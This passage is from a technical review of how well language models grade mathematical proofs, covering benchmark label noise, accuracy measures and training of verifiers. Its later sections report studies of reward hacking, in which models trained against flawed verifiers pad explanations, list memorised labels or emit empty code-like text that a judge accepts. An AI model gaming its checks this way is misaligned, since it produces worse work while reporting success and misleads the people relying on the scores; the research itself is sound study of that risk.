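Getting better at solving mathematics problems did not make the model noticeably better at marking solutions, as the "solving problems" row in the table shows. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 19,200 problems, with a reward for a correct final answer. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score on LeanPRM-Bench went only from 48.2 to 48.3. On the other four benchmarks, its score was slightly lower.

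*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of how accurately each of three sizes of an older model judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | After learning to solve | After learning to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

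Training models to solve problems sometimes improved their judging, but not reliably. Their judging scores changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, and the largest model became nearly as good a judge as it did through judge training. The reverse worked better, as models trained only to judge their own answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote shorter solutions, with the 7-billion-parameter model using about a quarter as many tokens.

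The controlled experiments, which change only one thing, show that rewarding correct answers is an unreliable way to produce a judge. Pandit and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, although they seem to conflict. Among the 29 verifiers they tested, the better judges were roughly the models that are better at hard mathematics, and the weak ones approved almost every step. They suggest that judging may require a minimum of solving ability. However, stronger models have usually had more training of many kinds, and any of it could have improved their judgement.

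### How far to trust the labels

The researchers checked their labels by having Claude Opus 5 review proofs without seeing the labels. In a sample of 99 proofs taken before the final filtering, it disputed the label on one of the 52 marked correct. Of the 47 marked incorrect, it found an error in 27 and no error in the other 20.

In a second audit, the same judge read 30 steps labeled "incorrect" from each of six kinds of error.

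| Reason recorded for the failure | Steps the judge found sound |
|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 |
| Misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 |
| Other | 26 of 30 |
| Misused automation | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 |

The first four are mostly failures to write correct Lean, and the researchers removed every proof that first failed for one of those reasons. They kept proofs that first failed for one of the last two reasons, even though the judge found 43% of those failed steps sound. These proofs make up about half of the remaining incorrect ones. If the judge was right, roughly a fifth of the remaining incorrect proofs have their first "error" at a sound step. This estimate doesn't include mistakes in the kinds of failure that the second audit didn't cover.

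The judge may have been too lenient, since a Claude model could overlook gaps that other Claude models left. But the researchers agree that most of these cases (13 in 30) are correct steps whose Lean line failed for formal reasons. Such noise would teach a verifier to object to correct steps, so it may explain some of the early objections on ProcessBench. It could also limit what training achieves. An 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 75.0 on LeanPRM-Bench, barely higher than the 4-billion-parameter model.

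Some of the test labels look doubtful too. Four commercial models, which scored between 71.7 and 80.3 on LeanPRM-Bench without special training, all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. In one of these, the task is to find four numbers whose product is a fourth power among 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 23. The proof sorts the numbers into 512 classes according to which of their nine prime exponents are odd, so any two numbers in the same class have a square product. Step 5 sets aside such pairs until at most 512 numbers are left. Step 6 collects the square roots of the pairs' products and assumes that they are all different.

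Lean rejected step 5, so the benchmark labels that step as the first error. But the sentence in step 5 is a standard argument and appears to be sound. The gap is in step 6, because different pairs can have the same product, as $1 \times 16$ and $2 \times 8$ do. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both identified step 6 as the first error, and the benchmark counted them as wrong. The Lean version of step 5 was apparently already counting roots, so it made a different claim from the sentence. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues present the example as a success for their verifier, which flagged step 5.

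### How errors on single steps add up

A proof fails if any of its steps fails, so a verifier that labels steps has to be much more reliable on each step than it needs to be on the whole proof. If it wrongly flags a correct step with probability $\varepsilon$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a correct proof of $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

| Steps in a correct proof | False alarms on 1% of steps | False alarms on 0.1% of steps |
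|---|---|---|
| 14 (LeanPRM's average) | 13% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

A verifier that accepts 99% of correct steps would reject most correct 100-step proofs. To reject fewer than 5% of them, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one correct step in 2,000.

Scoring each step with a probability causes the same problem. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so 100 steps rated 0.99 each give a score of 0.37. They noted a slight bias against longer solutions. This bias did little harm when choosing among many solutions to one problem, but a fixed acceptance threshold would heavily penalise long proofs.

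Assuming that false alarms are independent probably makes the table too pessimistic for LeanPRM. Its verifier reads the whole proof before labeling all the steps in one response, and it gets no reward for a correct proof if it flags even one step. Its false alarms may also cluster in proofs with unfamiliar notation or methods. If they all fell in the same few proofs, the verifier could flag 1% of steps and only 1% of correct proofs. The rate for whole proofs has to be measured on proofs of the intended length because it can't be calculated from the rate for steps.

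*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* shows, in a small test, that requiring every step to succeed can lead a verifier to reject valid proofs. Its method makes a model expand each step in detail and name the source of every fact it uses, and accepts a proof only if every expansion succeeds. The method rejected all ten flawed proofs, while the standard method rejected eight, but it also rejected three of the eleven valid ones. These three errors were systematic. In one case, the model rejected a proof for not stating that a certain kind of group consists of matrices, which specialists take for granted.

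### Faults that no single step shows

All of this assumes that a proof is correct if each of its steps is, but a proof with correct steps can still omit a case. For example, a proof that $n^2 + n$ is always even might consider only even $n$. Substituting $n = 2k$ gives $n^2 + n = 2(2k^2 + k)$, which is even. Every step is true and follows from the one before, but the proof doesn't cover odd $n$. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) lists omitted cases as fatal faults, along with a missing base case in an induction and circular reasoning.

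Lean catches such omissions because it keeps track of what remains to be proved. It would accept each line about even $n$ and then reject the finished proof. LeanPRM's labels must attach to individual steps, so when a proof stops short, its last step is labeled incorrect. One proof in the benchmark is supposed to show that the sum of several quadratic functions is zero at two different points. It derives an inequality, defines $S$ as a sum at step 19, and ends there. Step 19 is labeled incorrect even though a definition like this can't be false. The verifier from the longer training run flagged the step, while every other system in the comparison accepted all 19 steps.

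This convention lets step labels record a fault in the whole proof, but it requires marking a harmless sentence as wrong. The verifier also can't output that every step is correct but the proof is incomplete. The errors in the training data include missing cases, but the published results don't show how often the verifier catches them.

Other verifiers miss incomplete steps. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution to an olympiad problem about a real number $\alpha$, written as a whole number $m$ plus a remainder. The solution covers odd $m$ but ignores even $m$. Human annotators marked the step as incomplete, but an open 36-billion-parameter model accepted it. Catching the error requires working out which cases the problem allows and checking that the proof covers them all.

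Steps can also be correct without contributing to the conclusion. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem when training a generator on logic problems. A formal solver checks whether each conclusion follows from the facts it cites, and a program then works backwards from the final answer to find the steps that support it. Only those steps receive credit for a correct answer. The method works because the problems come with their premises in formal logic and the model has to declare which earlier steps it uses, information that prose proofs often omit.

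*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a multi-agent system for mathematical research, uses a global verifier to read the assembled proof as one argument after other reviewers have examined the parts. The verifier looks for omitted cases, definitions that change between sections, results used under the wrong assumptions, and a conclusion that differs from the original goal. Its verdict draws on several independent reviews, but one concrete fatal fault is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve.

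## How accurately today's models grade proofs

Researchers test a proof grader by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust more. While preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind had experts grade its internal models' proofs of 30 hard problems on a scale from 0 to 7. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) turned 1,000 of these graded proofs into a test called IMO-GradingBench. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or come close to selection mark 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect.

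The table compares these two collections with Hard2Verify and LeanPRM-Bench.

| Test | Proofs | Who set the labels | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 | Human experts | Any proof below 7 points, if the test asks for a yes-or-no verdict |
| Open Proof Corpus | 5,062, with 292 in the test for graders | 13 olympiad-trained judges | Any proof with more than the small omissions that the guidelines allow |
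| Hard2Verify | 200 | 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees | Any step with a mistake, a missing case or a misapplied theorem, and any step that relies on one |
| LeanPRM-Bench | 200 | Lean, with a language model's review | The first step that fails in Lean, and every later step |

A proof with one small gap could therefore be correct in the Open Proof Corpus and wrong in IMO-GradingBench.

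Experts also disagree about individual proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2.$$

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The true rate may be higher, because two judges who overlook the same error will agree. Pandit and colleagues tried to remove such oversights from Hard2Verify with three rounds of review after the first annotation. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63.

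Against labels with a 5% error rate, a perfect grader would score about 95% and a second human judge about 90%. GPT-5 scored 89.3% on the corpus's test proofs with a single attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote of five, so Dekoninck and colleagues describe the best models as human-level judges. That holds for these problems, which are mostly from high-school competitions, but scores were lower on undergraduate proofs from the Putnam competition. GPT-5 scored 83.6% on those, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.4% to 70.9%.

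### What balanced accuracy measures

About 30% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench are fully correct. A grader that calls every proof wrong would be right 70% of the time without reading any of them. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on correct and wrong proofs:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct proofs accepted}}{\text{all correct proofs}} + \frac{\text{wrong proofs rejected}}{\text{all wrong proofs}}\right).$$

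If 70 out of 100 proofs are wrong, a grader that marks every proof wrong rejects all 70 but accepts none of the 30 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0% + 100%)/2, or 50%, the same as expected from tossing a coin.

The Open Proof Corpus reports raw accuracy. Because 36% of its test proofs are correct, a grader that marked every proof wrong would score about 64%, which is higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

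Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, which matters to anyone who relies on the accepted proofs. The three graders below all have a balanced accuracy of 85%. The last column assumes that 30% of the proofs they grade are correct.

| Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 62% |
| 85% | 85% | 71% |
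| 75% | 95% | 87% |

### How the models score

Pandit and colleagues published both rates for the models they tested in 2025. A solution counts as correct here only if every step is.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% |
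| o3 | 90.5% | 75.9% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6% | 58.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 20.3% | 58.9% |

The weaker general-purpose models fail mainly by accepting flawed work. GPT-5 tended instead to reject correct solutions, and did so for one in seven. GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied QED-Nano's rewards, accepted almost a quarter of the flawed solutions when it had no marking scheme.

A model can correctly reject a flawed solution but misidentify the error. The published rates imply that GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it flagged matched the annotators' first error in only about 107 of them.

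The scores below come from *LeanPRM* and date from October 2026. Both companies have since released newer models. The first two columns give balanced accuracy, and the third gives the share of proofs on which the model labelled every step correctly.

| Model | IMO-GradingBench | Hard2Verify | LeanPRM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
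| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2 | 85.5 | 75.3 |

All four models score lower on Hard2Verify than GPT-5 did a year earlier. This probably doesn't mean models have got worse at grading, because the two studies used different prompts. Hard2Verify also has only 42 fully correct solutions, so rejecting one more of them lowers a model's balanced accuracy by 1.2 points. IMO-GradingBench is larger and better suited to ranking models, but even the best of the four is far from reliable on it.

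These models had only the problem and the proof. Luong and colleagues also built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro that receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. Averaged over 30 problems, its grades for 14 public models had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with human grades, but averaging hides mistakes on single proofs. The grader often misses errors like the one in a proof that showed $A$ is at least $B$ and at least $C$, then wrongly concluded that $B$ is at least $C$. It also marked an unusual proof as entirely wrong because a lemma left out one condition, while the human grader gave it 6 points out of 7. Overall, though, it tends to be too generous.

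Models have particular trouble grading their own proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 graded 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85–88% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own proofs, though Qwen3-235B was not.

### The 26 proofs that four models mislabelled

All four models in the October 2026 table mislabelled the same 26 of LeanPRM-Bench's 200 proofs. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be less than one. Some overlap is inevitable because some proofs are harder than others, but these 26 make up about two thirds of Claude Opus 5's errors and almost half of Claude Sonnet 5's.

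A model can correctly reject a flawed proof and still mislabel it by placing the error one step too late. Two of the models did this on the proof about fourth powers described earlier.

Wrong labels could explain most of the 26. In the audit of LeanPRM's data, the judge rated 43% of the steps flagged for two kinds of mathematical error as sound. If that rate held for every kind of error, about 40 of the benchmark's 100 incorrect proofs would have their first "error" marked at a sound step. But the judge was Claude Opus 5, one of the four models being evaluated, so the audit isn't conclusive. *LeanPRM* attributes other cases to labelling conventions, such as marking the last step wrong when a proof ends too soon.

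The four models could also plausibly share a blind spot. Three of them are Claude models, and Claude models wrote the proofs. But the fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from a different company, so both companies' models would have to have the same blind spot.

One of LeanPRM's small verifiers gave eight of the 26 exactly the same labels as the benchmark's. This is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the verifier was trained on labels produced in the same way and may have learned their mistakes.

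Human experts could settle most of these cases. Several mathematicians would grade the 26 proofs, mixed in with others from the benchmark, without seeing the labels or the models' answers. They would record separately whether each proof is valid and where its first error is. If they found the flaw that Lean flagged in a proof that the models accepted, the models would all have missed the same real error. If they found the proof sound, the label would be wrong. If they agreed that the proof fails but placed the error at another step, the models' verdict would be right and only the location of the error would be in dispute.

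Researchers could also have someone write a new Lean version of each disputed sentence. If Lean accepted the new version, the original failure probably came from a poor translation. To test whether the models are missing a real flaw, researchers could repair the supposed flaw and have the models grade both versions. A model that can't detect the flaw would accept both.

### Why one benchmark can mislead

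The NVIDIA study *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* found that a grader can do well on the Open Proof Corpus without assessing any mathematics. The researchers trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of each problem and proof. It graded 75.3% of the test proofs correctly, about five points above Claude Sonnet 4. They also tested a rule that answers "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle", "correct" if the text contains a line of three dashes, and "incorrect" otherwise. The rule is based on two patterns. Models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with such dashes. The rule scored 65.1%, only a point better than always answering "incorrect", so the classifier is the stronger evidence of a shortcut.

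The study also describes the corpus's labels as too noisy for testing strong graders. It gives 90.4% as the accuracy of a human labeller, but that figure is the rate at which two judges agreed, and the ceiling on measured accuracy is probably nearer 95%. Label noise is still a reasonable concern for models that already score about 90%.

To check for shortcuts, the researchers added solutions to 19 hard problems with known final answers. Each problem had equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so recognising the type of problem could not help a grader. They then trained Qwen3-30B as a judge, using reinforcement learning on the corpus's training proofs. The proof results below come from a separate set of 204 competition proofs.

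| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs that were correct | 23% | 54% |
| Correct proofs accepted | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| Accepted solutions that had the right final answer | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with the right final answer accepted | 67% | 17% |

Training seems to have mostly made the judge stricter, although the proof results alone suggest a great improvement. The final-answer results imply that the judge went from accepting about 44% of the solutions with wrong answers to about 10%, but it also rejected most of those with right answers. Some of those rejections may be deserved, since a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. But if the judge had become better at finding mathematical errors, a clearly larger share of the solutions it accepted should have had the right answer. That share rose by only about two points, which is within the noise.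 The researchers suspect that the judge learned to notice stylistic faults such as missing justifications.

The wording of the prompt had a similar effect before training. With a general-purpose prompt, the judge accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, and the judge accepted 87% of the correct proofs. Published accuracy figures therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

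### Judging proofs singly or choosing among them

The NVIDIA study compares two ways to use a grader. In LLM-as-a-judge, the model reads one proof at a time and gives a verdict or score. In GenSelect, it reads two or more proofs together and picks the best, usually in a tournament of pairs. With 16 proofs, a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair is more accurate but takes 120.

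Dekoninck and colleagues tested two ways of choosing among eight o4-mini proofs per problem. Picking the proof with the best individual grade raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and comparing the proofs in a tournament raised it to 47%. Individual grading stopped improving after about five proofs, while tournaments kept improving. A likely reason is that a lenient grader gives several proofs full marks, which leaves no way to choose between them.

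A tournament picks a winner even if every proof is wrong. In one of the NVIDIA study's selection tests, only 14 of the 29 problems had a proof worth at least 6 points out of 7, so any winner on the other 15 was inadequate. Deciding whether to trust a proof therefore still requires grading it individually. For choosing among proofs, the study found that combining tournaments with individual grading was most effective for a given amount of computing.

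Combining different judges was less useful, since averaging their scores generally did no better than the best single judge. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over as many as 16 quick assessments by GPT-OSS-20B was hardly better than a single assessment, but letting the model reason for longer substantially improved its grading of steps.

### ProofVerifier's data and training

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to train graders on many styles of proof and many kinds of error without having people label every example. They took competition problems with reference solutions and had four models write new proofs, reword existing ones or fill in steps that the researchers had hidden. Proofs with filled-in steps read like reference solutions but are mostly wrong, which makes it harder for a grader to rely on style.

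Three models then made five judgements of each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five agreed. People checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model, and the researchers discarded any combination where the human checkers agreed with the models too rarely. They accepted 18 of the 30 combinations, with average agreement of 94.3%. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling all 20,904 training examples by hand. As with DeepSeek's automatic labels, a flawed proof can still enter the training data as correct if all the models overlook its flaw.

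Training was unstable at first, partly because the reward depended only on the final verdict and not on the long analysis before it. Early in training the model tended to accept proofs, and its acceptances were much shorter than its rejections. Standard GRPO gives each response the same total weight, so each token of a short response counts for more, and the analyses shrank almost to nothing. DAPO, a variant that weights every token equally, made them longer and more repetitive. *ProofVerifier* mixes the two. In a group of $G$ responses, each token of response $i$, which has length $L_i$, gets the weight

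$$w_i = 0.6 \cdot \frac{1}{G\,L_i} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{1}{\sum_j L_j}.$$

Suppose a group contains an acceptance of 100 tokens and a rejection of 900. GRPO gives each half of the total weight, DAPO gives them 10% and 90%, and the mixture gives them 34% and 66%.

The researchers also used another model to check the analyses for repeated phrases, loops and abrupt conclusions, and gave no reward to responses that contained them. That model flagged at most 2% of responses in the period they examined. Without this filter, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps after such text became noticeable. With both changes, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps.

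Training improved the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labelled proofs and from 70.2% to 81.3% on the Open Proof Corpus. The 8-billion-parameter version rejected about 57% of wrong proofs after training, up from 44%, and accepted about 90% of correct proofs both before and after.

Dekoninck and colleagues had trained a grader from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, using only the Open Proof Corpus. Yang and colleagues compared the two graders.

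| Grader | ProofVerifier's test | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Trained on the Open Proof Corpus | 64.6 | 82.0 |
| ProofVerifier | 76.8 | 75.7 |

Each trained grader did best on the test that most resembled its training data. Training on the Open Proof Corpus raised the score on that corpus by 11 points but lowered the score on the other test by 7, a loss that would have gone unnoticed if the corpus had been the only benchmark.

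## What happens when a generator is trained against a flawed verifier

A benchmark tests a grader on a fixed set of proofs, but in reinforcement learning the generator keeps changing, so the grader's error rate can rise during training even if the grader stays the same. This can lead to reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, which researchers also call over-optimisation, in 2023 for the kind of reward model used in RLHF. They used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality, and the gap between the two models' scores grew with more optimisation.

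The gold model was also learned, so it could have had its own faults. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task where a program can compute the true reward for every attempt. This let them compare measured and true quality throughout training, whereas the inspection of QED-Nano's proofs was small and covered only finished ones.

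### A task with an exact reward

The generator in this experiment explains access-control decisions. An access-control policy is a list of rules for allowing or blocking requests, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The possible values combine into 124,416 situations, few enough for a program to compute the policy's decision for each.

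The program can also work out which features of a request matter. It holds some features fixed and varies all the others. If the decision never changes, the fixed features are sufficient to explain it. If none of them can be dropped, they are a minimal sufficient reason. Suppose a policy blocks a request exactly when the user isn't logged in, the tool sends data outside the company and the data are confidential. Those three features are the minimal sufficient reason for any block, and the user's role is irrelevant.

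An explanation earns a high reward for citing the features that matter and no others. Let $P$ be the share of its cited features that matter, and $R$ the share of a minimal sufficient reason that it cites. The reward is

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

less penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites exactly the three features above scores 1. If it pads the list with five irrelevant features, $R$ is still 1 but $P$ falls to 3/8, and the score drops to 0.55.

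Arunkumar and colleagues then built verifiers with one flaw each. The outcome-only verifier ignores the reasons and checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, and the recall-only verifier rewards $R$ and ignores $P$. Neither of these two can detect padding. Others misread some of the cited features at random, confuse similar features, or use an out-of-date policy with one rule missing. The last verifier uses a language model to read the explanation and list the features it cites.

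### Selection error

Before training, the researchers tested these verifiers on explanations of known quality. Their main measure was selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. For explanations $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is truly better, and a verifier $V$,

$$\text{selection error} = \Pr\big(V(a) > V(b)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(V(a) = V(b)\big).$$

A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and a random one has 0.5. Overscoring every attempt by the same amount affects neither selection error nor GRPO.

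They also recorded whether each verifier was optimistic, scoring explanations too high on average, or pessimistic, scoring them too low.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained against each verifier for 150 steps, and its true quality was measured on policies it hadn't seen. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier supplying the reward | Selection error | True quality after training |
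|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Out-of-date policy | 0.023–0.042, depending on the missing rule | 0.875, 0.840 |

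Training with the exact reward raised true quality to 0.871 on average. With the sufficiency verifier, the measured reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667, because the model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The number of features it cited, out of ten, rose from about 6 to 7.5 in one run and from about 5 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The recall-only verifier also led to padding, which suggests that the cause was a failure to detect padding rather than a peculiarity of one formula.

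The outcome-only verifier failed differently. Almost every attempt stated the right decision, so all the attempts in a group usually earned the same reward. The model received no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and its true quality ended close to where it started.

At a random misreading rate of 5% per feature, the model still improved, but at 15% and 30% it ended worse than it began. With ten features, a 15% rate means that about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading ($1 - 0.85^{10}$). The training algorithm also mattered. Without a limit on the size of each update, an earlier run with 15% noise collapsed to a score of 0.083.

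Flaws that mostly preserved the ranking did little damage. An out-of-date policy could be wrong on up to 10% of all decisions, depending on which rule was missing, but runs with this flaw ended about as well as runs with the exact reward.

The language-model judge, Claude Haiku, also did no measurable harm. Training against it ended at 0.865, and its selection error on the training policies was 0.090. But this was a single run, and the judge only had to list which features an explanation cited. The exact program then decided whether those features mattered, whereas a proof verifier has to make both judgements.

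### How much of this replicated

Define damage as the true quality reached with the exact reward minus the true quality reached with a flawed verifier. In the first set of runs, damage was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that provide a learning signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier gives the model something wrong to aim at, such as padding, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good work.

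Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula after the runs had finished, and its constants changed to 0.57 and 0.18 when they repeated the work with different software and a second model. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage for a given selection error, but the size of the difference was very uncertain.

The damage from the sufficiency verifier was positive in all ten repeat runs and clearly distinguishable from noise in seven, but it ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it. A weak starting model did suffer little damage. Preparing one model better before reinforcement learning raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, perhaps because a model needs some skill before it can exploit a verifier.

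These experiments used models of about 4 billion parameters and one kind of task, so we can't use them to predict how much damage to expect in a system that writes proofs. They do show that the measured reward can be nearly perfect while the model's work gets worse.

A good benchmark score can hide the problem too. When tested on real access-control policies, the padding model had the highest overall score of any version, 0.779. It still cited almost every feature, but about 70% of those features were relevant there, so padding lowered its score only slightly.

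### Exploits in other systems

A deterministic checker can have the same weakness as a learned verifier. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models labelled examples and asked for a general rule that explains the labels. The checker was a program that tested only whether the answer labelled each example correctly, so a model could pass by listing each example's label without finding any rule.

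The researchers trained two copies of a model, one with this check and one with a stricter check that first renamed the objects in the examples. A real rule still works after renaming, but a memorised list fails. A gap between measured and true reward appeared midway through training with the weaker check and kept widening, while it stayed near zero with the stricter one.

Finished models also took this shortcut. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at its low reasoning setting, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. The older models in the test that had not been trained with RLVR never used it. The models differ from one another in many other ways, so the controlled training runs are better evidence that the weak check caused the behaviour.

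Exploits can also emerge without being planted. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that operate a simulated smartphone. Its verifier checks some details for exact matches and uses a language model to judge free text, such as the wording of a message. When the team used an early version of the verifier as a reward, an agent working on search tasks learned to fill its final message with increasingly complex code-like text that contained no useful information but that the judge accepted.

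Many judges have such flaws, and a generator finds only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which it would find first. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer to mathematics problems, such as a bare claim to be correct. They reasoned that training can reinforce an exploit only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it, and defined its exposure as

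$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in a training step, $p$ is how often the untrained generator produces this kind of answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

The runs used $N = 256$. An exploit's exposure is $N$ times the fraction of responses that contain it times the rate at which the judge accepts it. An exploit that appears in 0.5% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. Another that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. The generator should find the second one first, even though the judge rejects it far more often.

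The generator exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. On hard problems, the generator exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model that judge was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three.

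All the exploitation happened on hard problems. When most honest attempts fail, an accepted exploit may be the only success in its group, and GRPO gives it a large advantage. On hard problems this advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones. Proof verifiers are most useful on problems that the generator rarely solves, so training against them may carry the same risk.

These results come from a small, 1.5-billion-parameter generator, and the researchers had to plant the exploits. Only 19 of almost 175,000 ordinary responses from the generator contained one, and runs without planted exploits showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment therefore predicts which known flaw a generator will find first, but it doesn't show how often generators find flaws on their own.

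### Evidence that a flawed verifier can be good enough

Other experiments are more reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs while corrupting the unit test results. In the main experiment, each group of attempts had a fixed chance of having every test result reversed, from pass to fail or fail to pass. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.890 with clean rewards. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, fell by two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. With only 90 test problems, however, the results are also compatible with losses of several points at the lower noise levels.

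The algebra of GRPO explains this tolerance. Reversing a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At 20% noise, the model receives on average 60% of the correct signal, which still points in the right direction. At 50% noise, the signal vanishes, although a separate penalty for badly formatted answers remained intact in this experiment.

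Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild error because it preserves the sizes of the differences between attempts. When the researchers corrupted attempts separately, at a rate of 10%, the model's best score was between 0.85 and 0.86, compared with 0.89 for reversed groups, though they ran few repeats. Arunkumar and colleagues also corrupted attempts separately, which may partly explain why noise hurt their model more.

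The second piece of evidence is *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a study of ideas for machine-learning research. Testing such ideas requires expensive experiments, so Bai, Zhang and colleagues trained critics to predict whether a proposed change would improve a program, using the results of about 28,000 real experiments as labels. The larger critic correctly predicted whether the result would be better, equal or worse 63% of the time.

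Despite that accuracy, the critic was a useful source of rewards. The researchers froze it and trained a 35-billion-parameter idea generator using only its votes as rewards, with no experiments. On two selected tasks, the generator's ideas generally improved for up to 160 training steps. The critic had learned from earlier experiments on both tasks, though, so the result doesn't show that it would have worked on unfamiliar ones. The test was also fairly short, and an exploit might have appeared later.

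It may have helped that another model implemented each idea and wrote the critic a neutral summary without persuasive claims. The generator therefore couldn't influence the critic through its wording, as it could in the *Gaia2* experiment. Bai and colleagues did not test how much this design contributed.

### Errors that average out and errors that a generator learns

The difference between random and systematic errors reconciles the two sets of results. Two verifiers might each accept 1% of wrong answers before the generator is trained. One accepts them at random, while the other accepts every wrong answer that contains a particular phrase, which appears in 1% of them. A benchmark would measure the same false-positive rate for both.

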